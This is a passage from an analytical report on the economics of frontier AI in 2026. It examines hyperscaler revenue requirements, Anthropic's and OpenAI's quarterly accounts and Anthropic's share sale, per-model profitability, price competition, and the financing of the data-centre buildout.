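Other estimates are closer together. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, October 2026) cites a comparison by Callum Williams of *The Economist* in which the companies need $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year in added AI revenue by 2030. It describes this as five to six times current revenue on the most general assumptions, which implies that current revenue is around $500 billion. Bernstein and Cummings's own September article implied $180 billion for the six hyperscalers. Analysts therefore roughly agree on how much revenue is needed but disagree widely on how much AI already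 earns. They agree on the target partly because analysts who start from similar spending forecasts tend to reach similar revenue requirements.

### What could close the gap

Revenue may grow faster than the sceptics expect. Goldman's study reports that public cloud revenue is growing by more than 45 per cent a year, above the 35 to 41 per cent needed to meet the ten-year requirement, and Anthropic's sales are growing much faster. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about $1.69 trillion in unfilled orders by mid-2026, up 152 per cent in a year. Goldman calculates that they need about $1 trillion in revenue over 2028 to 2030, equal to 59 per cent of those orders, to earn 15 per cent on their 2026 and 2027 spending.

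That comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Some of the orders will fall due before 2028 or after 2030, and equipment bought in other years will fill part of them. 赵 notes that the total includes commitments outside cloud computing and that much of it comes from a few AI developers, who can pay only if investors keep funding them. Such orders reflect what the developers plan to spend, so they are only indirect evidence of what the final customers will pay.

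金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026) reports that computing capacity currently sells for well above the long-run price Goldman Sachs assumes. Goldman's target is about $11.6 billion a year from each gigawatt of capacity (data centres are measured by their power supply), while Morgan Stanley assumes that renting out chips brings in about $22.9 billion. Rents could therefore fall by almost half before chip owners missed Goldman's target. But Goldman expects companies to add 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 35 in 2027 and 57 in 2028, and nobody knows whether demand will grow quickly enough to support today's prices.

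Goldman Sachs expects the number of tokens processed each month to rise 24-fold between 2026 and 2030. With that growth, revenue would rise fivefold, about as much as in Williams's comparison, even if the average price of a token fell by almost 80 per cent, or about 33 per cent a year. Prices for a given level of performance have been falling faster than that, so revenue would grow that much only if customers kept moving to better, more expensive models.

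Chips may also stay useful for longer than the sceptics assume. Amazon says that its servers and networking equipment break even in about three years and last five or six, leaving two or three years of strong cash flow. It also says that its data-centre buildings last more than 30 years and can house five or six generations of servers. On Goldman's figures, running a gigawatt of capacity costs only about $0.8 billion a year, so an owner would keep old chips switched on even if their revenue fell by 90 per cent. The chips would then cover their electricity but do little to repay their purchase price. Where power or space is short, an owner may also replace working chips to make room for better ones. Old chips earn well for as long as computing capacity is scarce, so this reply and the one about prices could both fail if the scarcity ends.

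The third reply is that a narrow count of AI revenue misses gains elsewhere in the business. Meta, for example, can make money from a better advertising system without selling an AI product. S&P Global (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all say customers who run AI on their clouds also buy more ordinary cloud services. Bank of America's analysts, cited in Fortune (2025), divided the revenue the companies were pursuing over five years into about $500 billion from cloud services, $400 billion from advertising and $200 billion from AI subscriptions. They also found that between 2021 and 2024, each dollar of capital expenditure helped generate $0.90 of extra revenue the next year and $0.42 of extra earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

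Those earnings are roughly the cash margin in the payback example, where chips that last five years need to earn only $0.26 a year per dollar spent. If $0.42 were typical of AI spending and lasted for five years, the investment would be very profitable. However, the ratio appears to include growth that would have happened without the capital expenditure, and it comes from a period when budgets were much smaller. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts hyperscaler spending this year at about $800 billion, not all of it for AI. To repeat the old ratio, the companies would have to add $720 billion to their revenue in 2027 alone.

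Goldman concludes that AI investment over the next 18 months should earn good returns overall, according to 钛媒体's *AI算力投资年化ROIC达15%？*. That is plausible if capacity stays scarce and the chips last five years. But Goldman expects the spending planned for 2028 to 2030 to reach $4.14 trillion, more than twice the amount its return calculation covers, and it defers the question of whether that spending will earn a return.

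### Why the next model may still pay

A poor return on data centres is a loss for their owners, but a developer deciding whether to train another model compares the income it expects from that model with its remaining cost. Money already spent on chips affects this decision only through the price of using them.

If hyperscalers build too much, the price of renting chips falls, which lowers the return on their clusters but makes a new model easier to justify. 80,000 Hours expects one training run to cost $6 billion on a $60 billion cluster of chips. If a glut halved the rent, the run would cost $3 billion, and the owner of the cluster would bear the loss. Under the investment rule p × s × V > C, a developer that has an even chance of success and keeps a tenth of the value created would then need users to gain $60 billion from the model instead of $120 billion.

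The calculation is similar for Google, which owns both its chips and its models. Its real cost of using a chip for training is whatever the chip would otherwise have earned, which is very little in a glut.

When chips are scarce, their owners can take much of the return on a model that someone else trained. Morgan Stanley estimates that selling access to models returns 46 per cent for a company that owns its infrastructure, but only 25 per cent for one that rents. It estimates a return of about 31 per cent on renting out chips.

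Cheap computing would not protect developers for long, though. A hyperscaler that loses money on one generation of data centres has less reason to build the next, so developers might lack a large enough cluster to train the model after next. Cheap chips would also be available to every competitor, and the savings might go to customers as lower prices. Private investors value AI developers as though they will capture the gains from AI if the hyperscalers do not, but Research Affiliates, an investment firm, calls the evidence for this "thin".

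## What AI developers earn and spend

Until autumn 2026, outsiders had to judge AI developers' finances from leaks and estimates. Anthropic then applied to sell shares to the public and had to publish its accounts. OpenAI is still private, but reporters have seen the figures it gives its investors. These figures allow a fairly direct test of the self-financing threshold.

### Anthropic's third quarter

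On 2 November, Anthropic amended its prospectus to add results for July to September 2026. Revenue was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Operating expenses rose faster than revenue from the second quarter to the third, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million operating loss. The second quarter is the only profitable one of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

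Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Demand exceeded those bookings, so Anthropic had to rent more capacity at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts. If the short-term compute had cost a third less under a long contract, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

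Anthropic also reports an "adjusted" operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation-matching charge. This margin fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because of expensive short-term compute. A 15% margin is about $2.5 billion, so the excluded items total roughly $3.1 billion, of which about $1.1 billion is not donation matching and is presumably mostly stock-based pay. There is a reasonable case for ignoring the donation charge when asking whether the business covers its costs. Stock-based pay is harder to ignore, because without it Anthropic would have to offer its staff more cash. Excluding only the donation charge gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

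Anthropic's loss after all items was much larger, at $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, and it made headlines. Most of it comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's value rises, so does the value of the shares it owes the lenders, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing and other AI infrastructure rose 382% from a year earlier, while its revenue rose 1,127%. It therefore spent about 60% less on this infrastructure for each dollar of revenue.

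### Whether sales already pay for the next model

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion nearly covered its expenses of $34.5 billion, which included research and the training of models it had not yet released. The shortfall of $1.26 billion was smaller than the donation charge alone.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the original filing, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion. It also notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its lifetime and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic has therefore built one of the leading families of AI models using only about $10 billion of its investors' money.

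However, Anthropic has purchase commitments and leases totaling $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That includes about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud, and Deutscher reports deals worth more than $100 billion each with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX. Very little of this appears in Anthropic's accounts yet, because the company records most of the cost only as it uses the capacity.

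Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest spread out to 2045, according to MarketWatch. The first amount is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, $68 billion. Payments then average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Compute and infrastructure costs have equaled at least 52% of revenue so far this year. For payments of $116 billion a year to equal 52% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $224 billion in annual revenue, 3.3 times the third-quarter rate.

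Anthropic would reach that level within a year if its revenue kept growing at the third-quarter rate of 47% a quarter. But growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus not to expect comparable rates, or any growth at all. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic will need even more compute than it has signed for.

Operating profit will also become a less reliable guide to cash flow. Anthropic plans to build its own data centres as well as rent, partly to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity. A company that builds a data centre pays for it at the start but spreads the cost over many years in its accounts, so it can report a profit while spending more cash than it takes in. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told clients that Anthropic had used capital efficiently so far but that building data centres would test that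 efficiency.

### The share sale

Anthropic has raised much of the money it needs for this expansion from outside investors. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It increased the number of shares on sale from 825 million to 980 million. According to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), the company would receive about $79.4 billion, or up to $92 billion if the banks used an option to sell extra shares. Seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price.

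The shares began trading the next day at $111.50 and had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). CBS News gives the amount raised as $81.3 billion, which is 980 million shares at $83 each. The gap between that and $79.4 billion probably reflects shares sold by existing holders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company would not receive the proceeds from those shares.

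Before the sale, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. The sale and the partners' purchases bring that to about $250 billion. Anthropic covers its current costs, but it is taking in more than $100 billion from investors and has not passed the self-financing threshold for the models it plans to build. It may have wanted the money as insurance, or because the price was good, but its sales would have to grow much larger to cover its commitments without it.

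### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI is much further from breaking even than Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up from $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but its adjusted operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With stock-based pay included, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue, compared with Anthropic's $1.03.

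Comparing the two companies by revenue is slightly unfair because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This difference affects ratios based on revenue but not the size of the losses in dollars.

OpenAI's losses are shrinking relative to its revenue. Its audited accounts for 2025, made public by the press rather than a regulator, showed an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, noted that nearly half of the year's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, both a supplier and a part-owner. The loss per dollar of revenue has fallen from $1.60 in 2025 to about $1.35 in the latest quarter, but OpenAI now loses more in six months than it did in all of 2025.

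OpenAI also told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, which is its latest pace of sales projected over a year. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) pointed out that this was $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month earlier. Booked revenue is better evidence than annualised revenue, which assumes that the pace of sales will hold.

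Google does not face the same test, because it can pay for Gemini, its family of AI models, out of its search and advertising profits. It also rents chips to Anthropic and owns Anthropic shares, so it gains from Anthropic's success even if that hurts Gemini. Google easily meets the affordability threshold. But its parent company, Alphabet, does not publish separate accounts for Gemini, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google's AI income covers its AI costs, as the self-financing threshold requires. Despite its profits, Alphabet has begun raising money on the public markets, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

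### A profitable model inside a loss-making company

Losses like these can be misleading if, as in Amodei's simplified example, each model earns back what it cost and the company loses money only because it is spending on the next one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a similar argument.

Three generations of models show how the losses build up. Suppose model A costs $1 billion to train, B costs $5 billion and C costs $25 billion. Each is sold for one year and brings in four times its training cost. Half of that revenue pays for inference. Amounts below are in billions of dollars.

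| Year | Revenue | Cost of inference | Cost of training | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (model A) | −1 |
| 2 | 4 (from A) | 2 | 5 (model B) | −3 |
| 3 | 20 (from B) | 10 | 25 (model C) | −15 |
| 4 | 100 (from C) | 50 | 0 | +50 |

Models A, B and C earn profits of $1 billion, $5 billion and $25 billion after all their costs. Yet the company reports a bigger loss each year until it stops training in year 4, when its cumulative profit reaches $31 billion. If it instead trained a fourth model for $125 billion that year, it would lose $75 billion in year 4.

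In general, if a model costs C to train, earns m dollars after inference for each dollar of training, and has a successor that costs g times as much, the company's result for the year is

(m − g) × C

The model repays its training cost if m is greater than 1, ignoring the cost of capital. The company makes a profit that year only if m is greater than g. In the table, m is 2 and g is 5, so the company loses money. It would break even if each model cost only twice as much as the last.

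*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a version of the argument based on chips. A developer that keeps half its revenue after inference can use half its compute to serve customers and pay for the other half to do research. But if it expects to have three times as much compute next year, and wants to spend as much on research now as it will then spend on serving customers, it needs 1.5 times all the compute it has today for research alone. It cannot pay for that without outside funding. On this view, the losses come from the speed of expansion and would end when expansion slowed.

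The arithmetic is sound, but it proves nothing about real companies until someone measures m.

### What one model earned

Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI made the fullest attempt to compare a model's revenue with its costs, in their study of GPT-5. They estimated that while GPT-5 was the flagship model, OpenAI earned about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference, $1 billion on staff, $0.5 billion on marketing, and $0.2 billion on legal and office costs. OpenAI therefore roughly broke even before research costs, but it also owed Microsoft about 20% of revenue under their agreement, which left it with a loss.

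The per-model argument usually leaves out those other costs. Even without them, gross profit was $2 billion and research spending was $5 billion, so m was about 0.4. At half a billion dollars of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to repay the research, but it was the flagship for only four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

If anything, this estimate overstates GPT-5's returns. The $6 billion includes everything OpenAI sold in the period, including older models. The $5 billion covers only research in the four months before launch and excludes work on the earlier reasoning models that made GPT-5 possible. According to the same study, in all of 2025 OpenAI had about $4 billion left after paying for inference and spent $15 billion on research and development.

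Serving free users is a large part of the problem. In 2025, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion running models for paying users and around $4 billion for free ones. Without the cost of free users, its margin on $13.1 billion of revenue would have been about 66%, close to that of an ordinary software company. Sevilla and colleagues thought advertising might bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year. By August 2026, OpenAI's advertising sales were running at $1 billion a year.

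Older models may also earn higher margins than the flagship. FutureSearch, a research firm, found that OpenAI's overall margin on inference stayed above 50% through 2025 because customers moved to cheaper, older models and enterprise contracts. It put the margin on the newest models nearer 30%. If so, a model can keep earning back its cost long after its successor appears. But FutureSearch takes the 30% figure from Epoch's study, which covers all of OpenAI's products and its free users, so the evidence for a gap between old and new models is weaker than it looks.

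Anthropic's results support Amodei's argument better. In 2024 the company spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar it earned, according to the investor Tunguz. By December 2025 it was projecting a gross margin of about 40%. Tunguz also quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who has since said that $10 spent on inference can bring Anthropic $50 in revenue, which would be a margin of 80%. Patel was describing the highest figure Anthropic had reached, so the average is probably lower.

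A rough calculation from the accounts supports the direction of his claim. If compute made up half of Anthropic's expenses in the third quarter of 2026, it cost nearly $9 billion. That was 382% more than a year earlier, which means Anthropic was spending about $1.8 billion a quarter, or $7 billion a year, on compute for training and inference at that time. At the old 40% margin, its gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 would be $6.8 billion, about as much as a full year of compute cost at the previous year's rate.

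That makes it likely that the models Anthropic developed in 2025 have repaid their cost, even with salaries included. It is weaker evidence about the models on sale in the third quarter, because Anthropic developed some of them in 2026, when it was spending far more. It also can't be used to predict m for a model that costs ten times as much.

### If growth stops

Training costs and revenue could stop growing at different times. If developers no longer needed bigger models but customers kept paying, developers would earn the profits shown in the last row of the table. They would struggle to cover their costs if compute bills kept rising after customer spending levelled off.

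Anthropic is exposed to the second case because it has fixed its costs years ahead, while its customers have made no matching commitments. They can leave at any time, as Kahn stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, Anthropic's compute commitments would exceed its total revenue by about $160 billion by the end of 2030. The roughly $250 billion it now has available would cover that gap, but salaries and other costs would use up much of the rest. It could try to rent out spare capacity, but other developers would probably be cutting back at the same time.

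Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, estimated a smaller effect on Anthropic's value. He thought it might fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if the company spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue failed to keep up. Anthropic's commitments for that period are still well below that amount.

The table's figures also depend on a developer being able to stop training and still sell its last model for a full year. GPT-5 held the lead for three months, which suggests that this might not be possible. Rivals are already pushing prices down, and price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

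### Which thresholds the accounts support

AI developers can now afford to train the next generation of models. Anthropic spent $5 billion in a single quarter on short-notice compute alone, and Bengio and colleagues projected that a whole next-generation training run would cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

Anthropic's sales nearly cover its current research, but it has raised outside capital for a much larger expansion. OpenAI still depends on investors for more than half of its spending. The most useful measure of self-financing is cash flow after the cost of building data centres. If Anthropic could meet its payments through 2027 without drawing on the share sale, it would be self-financing even at the expanded scale.

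The commercial threshold is harder to judge, because company accounts combine the costs and income of several models. Anthropic has probably passed it with its 2025 models, but OpenAI probably had not with GPT-5. To settle the question for newer models, a developer would need to publish how much it spends on compute for inference and for research, and how much each model earns in the months after it is replaced. An investor would also want to know how much of the research for one model carried over to the next, but even the developer may not be able to measure that.

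## Whether developers can keep the value they create

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, a margin of 85%, according to Kahn. Palazzolo cites this margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* in response to people who doubt that AI is profitable. A year earlier, on the same measure, Anthropic spent about 88 cents of every dollar it earned on serving customers.

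Developers spend most of that margin on research for later models. The margin lasts only while customers pay far more than it costs to serve them, and competitors have a strong incentive to offer those customers a lower price. By doing so, competitors can reduce s, the developer's share of the value in the investment rule p × s × V > C, even if the model remains just as useful.

### How competition could remove the reward

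Suppose two developers have each spent $10 billion training models that customers cannot tell apart. Running either model costs $1 for a typical job, and customers would pay up to $5. If both charge $5, either one can take the other's customers by charging $4.90. The other then charges $4.80, and each further cut is worth making until the price is close to $1. The $10 billion does not stop the fall, because neither developer can recover it by turning customers away. At $1 a job, both cover their running costs but recover none of their training costs. Commoditisation would then create an incentive barrier, because a developer that expects this outcome will not train the next model, even if customers would find it enormously useful.

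The essay *Is AI Really Eating the World?* applies the argument to AGI. If several developers reached AGI at about the same time, they would compete on price, and the gains would go to the drug companies, engineering firms and retailers that used it. The essay points out that GPT-4 had a substantial lead in March 2023, but within six months Anthropic had a comparable model, Claude 2. Jones had played down the risk of such competition in 2020.

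### What economists know about invention

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow argued that competitive markets invest too little in new knowledge, because it costs much less to copy than to produce. He also showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitive firm does, since some of the monopolist's new profit only replaces profit it already had.

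In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that American businesses outside farming kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. If s were 2%, a $10 billion model with an even chance of success would have to create $1 trillion of value, compared with $200 billion if s were 10%.

Nordhaus's figure doesn't transfer directly to AI. He counted only profit above the normal return on investment, while s also includes the income that covers the developer's costs. His figure is also an average across very different industries, and AI developers have some unusual protection because they can sell access to a model without handing it over and few companies can afford to train a competing one.

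But developers' leads are short. Suppose a model's value to users is spread evenly over ten years, and its developer leads for six months, keeps 40% of the value in that time, and then sells at cost. Six months is 5% of ten years, so the developer keeps 40% of 5%, or 2%, of the total. A developer can therefore have high margins today and still have a very low s.

### Falling prices and falling costs

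Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls five- to tenfold a year. This would not hurt developers if their costs fell as quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes about 1.3-fold of the yearly decline to better hardware and about threefold to better algorithms. Together these cut costs about 3.9-fold, which leaves a factor of 1.3 to 2.6 that may come from thinner margins. This remainder is very uncertain. On one science test, the 90% confidence interval for the contribution of algorithms runs from 1.5 to 6.8, so lower costs might explain nearly all of the fall in price.

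A model that sells for $5 a job and costs $1 to run would cost about 26 cents to run after a year of such progress. If its price fell fivefold over that year, to $1, the margin would fall from 80% to 74%. If the price fell tenfold, the margin would be 49%, and a second year of the same changes would push the price below cost.

Developers avoid this by replacing their models before it happens. In 2025, customers mostly used falling prices to buy better models. The average price paid stayed roughly flat while the price per unit of intelligence fell, according to the economist Andrey Fradkin's seminar summary in Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. This pattern seems to have weakened in 2026. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, cites data from Vercel, which routes requests to many models, in which the average cost per token fell to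 43% of its April level. Total spending still rose, so customers must have more than doubled the number of tokens they bought.

The top models have kept their list prices, but this has mattered little because their developers soon offered similar performance for less. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same base price as its predecessor, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Three weeks later, Anthropic offered similar performance in Claude Opus 5.5 for $4 and $20. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 on 3 September, and by the end of the month was selling the comparable GPT-6.1 Sol for $2 and $10. Arrow's argument implies that a monopolist would have had less reason to undercut its own best product so soon.

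Both companies attribute the price cuts to lower serving costs. But Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, told Nolan (2026, *What AI slowdown?*) that the price war is reducing the developers' ability to profit from AI.

Nolan reported that Anthropic lost about $600 million in revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters. That was about a tenth of the revenue growth it would otherwise have had. The true loss was probably smaller, because lower prices attract extra use. But Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of the third quarter, so the accounts for that quarter show very little of the effect of its price cut.

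### Competitors with no training bill

Some of the pressure comes from open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download and run. A company that hosts one did not pay to train it, so it can profit at prices too low to cover a developer's training costs. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, based on data from the model marketplace OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud.

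The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed ones by some months. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) connects their progress with OpenAI's summer price cuts and Anthropic's decision to abandon a planned increase. The pressure is clearest in the prices of small models. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens. In June, OpenAI released its small model GPT-5.6 Luna at $6, about 21 times as much. OpenAI cut Luna's price to $1.20 in July and charged $0.50 for its successor in September. Woolf notes that without the July cut, Luna would have compared badly with another DeepSeek model in OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

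Competitors can also learn from a closed model by buying its answers and training their own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to build a model called Alpaca by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) found that such imitations picked up the original's style much better than its accuracy. Distillation therefore probably shortens a lead without eliminating it. A developer can ban suspicious accounts, but it cannot stop every competitor from buying answers that it sells to the public.

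### Nvidia's share

So far, the chipmaker Nvidia has made the largest profits in AI. It earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua. That is a profit of 56 cents per dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of 3 cents per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI lost more than a dollar per dollar of revenue. Nvidia's profit was 2.4 times the two developers' combined revenue.

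Nvidia controls a scarce input, which is one way a company can keep value when its customers compete with one another. But comparing its profits with those of Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerates its advantage, because they deduct the cost of developing larger future models from today's income. Nvidia also records a sale at once, while the buyer has about five years to earn the money back. If the models do not bring in enough revenue over those years, Nvidia's customers will buy fewer chips.

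Large buyers are also looking for other suppliers. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that Anthropic has signed $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, another chip company. It also notes that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each of them. If the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers leaves out those payments, the 85% margin overstates what Anthropic keeps.

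### What protects a developer

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that customers want the most work completed per dollar, so the relevant price is the cost of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. Customers may therefore not care much about the price of a token. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, and an employee's time to check each attempt costs $5. A finished job then costs $5.10 ÷ 0.2, or $25.50. The developer of a better model that succeeds 90% of the time could charge nearly $18 per attempt and still be cheaper per finished job. If the cheap model's success rate rose to 80%, that developer could charge only about $0.74. A developer with a large lead can therefore charge a large premium, but most of it disappears before the competitor has fully caught up.

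Buyers' behaviour suggests that these differences matter. Demirer and colleagues, quoted in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, found that open models' share of tokens stayed below 30% despite the 90% discount. They also found that no single model dominated every use and that most firms concentrated their use on one model. Developers can also lose customers over quality. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to users' dislike of several Opus models and to the strength of Astra.

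It is less clear that products keep customers from switching. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but argues that switching costs last longer. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which companies have built into their software testing and compliance systems. Woolf disagrees, because many coding tools let a programmer change models with a single setting. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

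Data may not stop customers from switching either. Google's search engine improved with every search, while language models are trained mostly on text that competitors can also collect. Anthropic is trying to secure customers by contract instead, giving up some margin to offer cheaper tokens to those who commit to a minimum spend over several years. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, less than two months' sales at the third-quarter rate.

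A shortage of computing capacity also limits price wars. In the example of the two identical models, each developer could serve the whole market. But a developer whose chips are already busy gains nothing by attracting more customers, so it has no reason to cut its price. The shortage also raises costs. The extra capacity Anthropic rented at short notice helped push its compute costs up 77% in the third quarter. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline, which pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. If demand fell short of the capacity it had booked, Anthropic would have a strong reason to sell the spare capacity at almost any price above the extra cost of running it.

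Even if model developers lost their margins, chip and cloud companies might fund models to increase sales of their own products. At its current net margin, Nvidia could recover the cost of a $10 billion model it gave away if the model led to about $18 billion of extra chip sales. A cloud company could bundle a model with storage and other software. Research would continue, but independent developers would face competitors that didn't need to make money on models. But a free model would also help every other chipmaker and cloud company, so each might prefer to let another company pay for it.

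### Why rivals keep spending

Competition can make developers spend more on training even as it lowers their profits. Suppose developers A and B each earn $20 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and either can train a better model for $10 billion. If only one does, its income rises to $36 billion and the other's falls to $6 billion. If both do, they compete harder on price and earn $18 billion each. The table gives their profits after training costs, in billions of dollars.

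| | B trains | B does not train |
|---|---|---|
| A trains | A: 8, B: 8 | A: 26, B: 6 |
| A does not train | A: 6, B: 26 | A: 20, B: 20 |

A makes more profit by training whether B trains ($8 billion rather than $6 billion) or not ($26 billion rather than $20 billion). The same is true for B, so both train, and their combined profit falls from $40 billion to $16 billion. A monopolist would already make $40 billion from the old model. If a better model raised its income to $45 billion, it would have only $35 billion left after paying for the training, so it would keep selling the old one.

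Competition can support only so much spending. If training cost between $12 billion and $16 billion, only one of the two developers would find it worthwhile, and above $16 billion neither would. More intense competition has a similar effect. If cheap open models reduced each developer's income when both train from $18 billion to $14 billion, one developer would do better to drop out, even at the original cost of $10 billion.

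The example also shows why a slowdown is hard to arrange. An agreement not to train would restore the $40 billion in the table, but either developer could then gain $6 billion by breaking it. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both called for a coordinated slowdown at the frontier, though Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone.

Anthropic had about $13.9 billion left after serving its customers in the first half of 2026, and it spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research. If stopping that research would have cost it 70% of a similar income later, the spending was worthwhile just to protect that income. A loss that large is plausible if a developer that stops training loses its margins within months, as Patel suggested to Amodei. But if the next round of research cost ten times as much, Anthropic would need far more income at risk to justify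 the spending on those grounds alone.

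## Whether investors will keep paying until returns arrive

Competition gives developers a reason to keep training new models, but they still have to find the money. OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it earns, and Anthropic's sales cover its present costs but not the expansion it has committed to. The hyperscalers used to pay for data centres out of their own profits, but in 2026 their building plans exceeded those profits. Until AI income catches up with spending, AGI development depends on lenders and shareholders who could put their money elsewhere.

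### The size of the bill

In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimated that AI data centres in the United States will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. One gigawatt of capacity costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. He expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at that price. Most of the rest is for rising costs and early work on another 118 gigawatts that will open later.

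On these figures, AI will be the largest building boom in American history relative to the economy, but Van Nieuwerburgh has revised the comparison. The table compares the shares of GDP in the March draft with the later ones 许 reports in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*.

| Boom | March draft (% of GDP a year) | Later figures (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres | 2.8 | 3.6 |
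| Railways | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Interstate highways | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Electrification | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8 | 1.1 |

AI comes first in both columns, but its lead over the railways grew from about a sixth to about two-thirds in six months. The size of the lead depends on which years and spending the comparison includes, and on future growth. Real growth of 4% a year would lower AI's share to about 3%.

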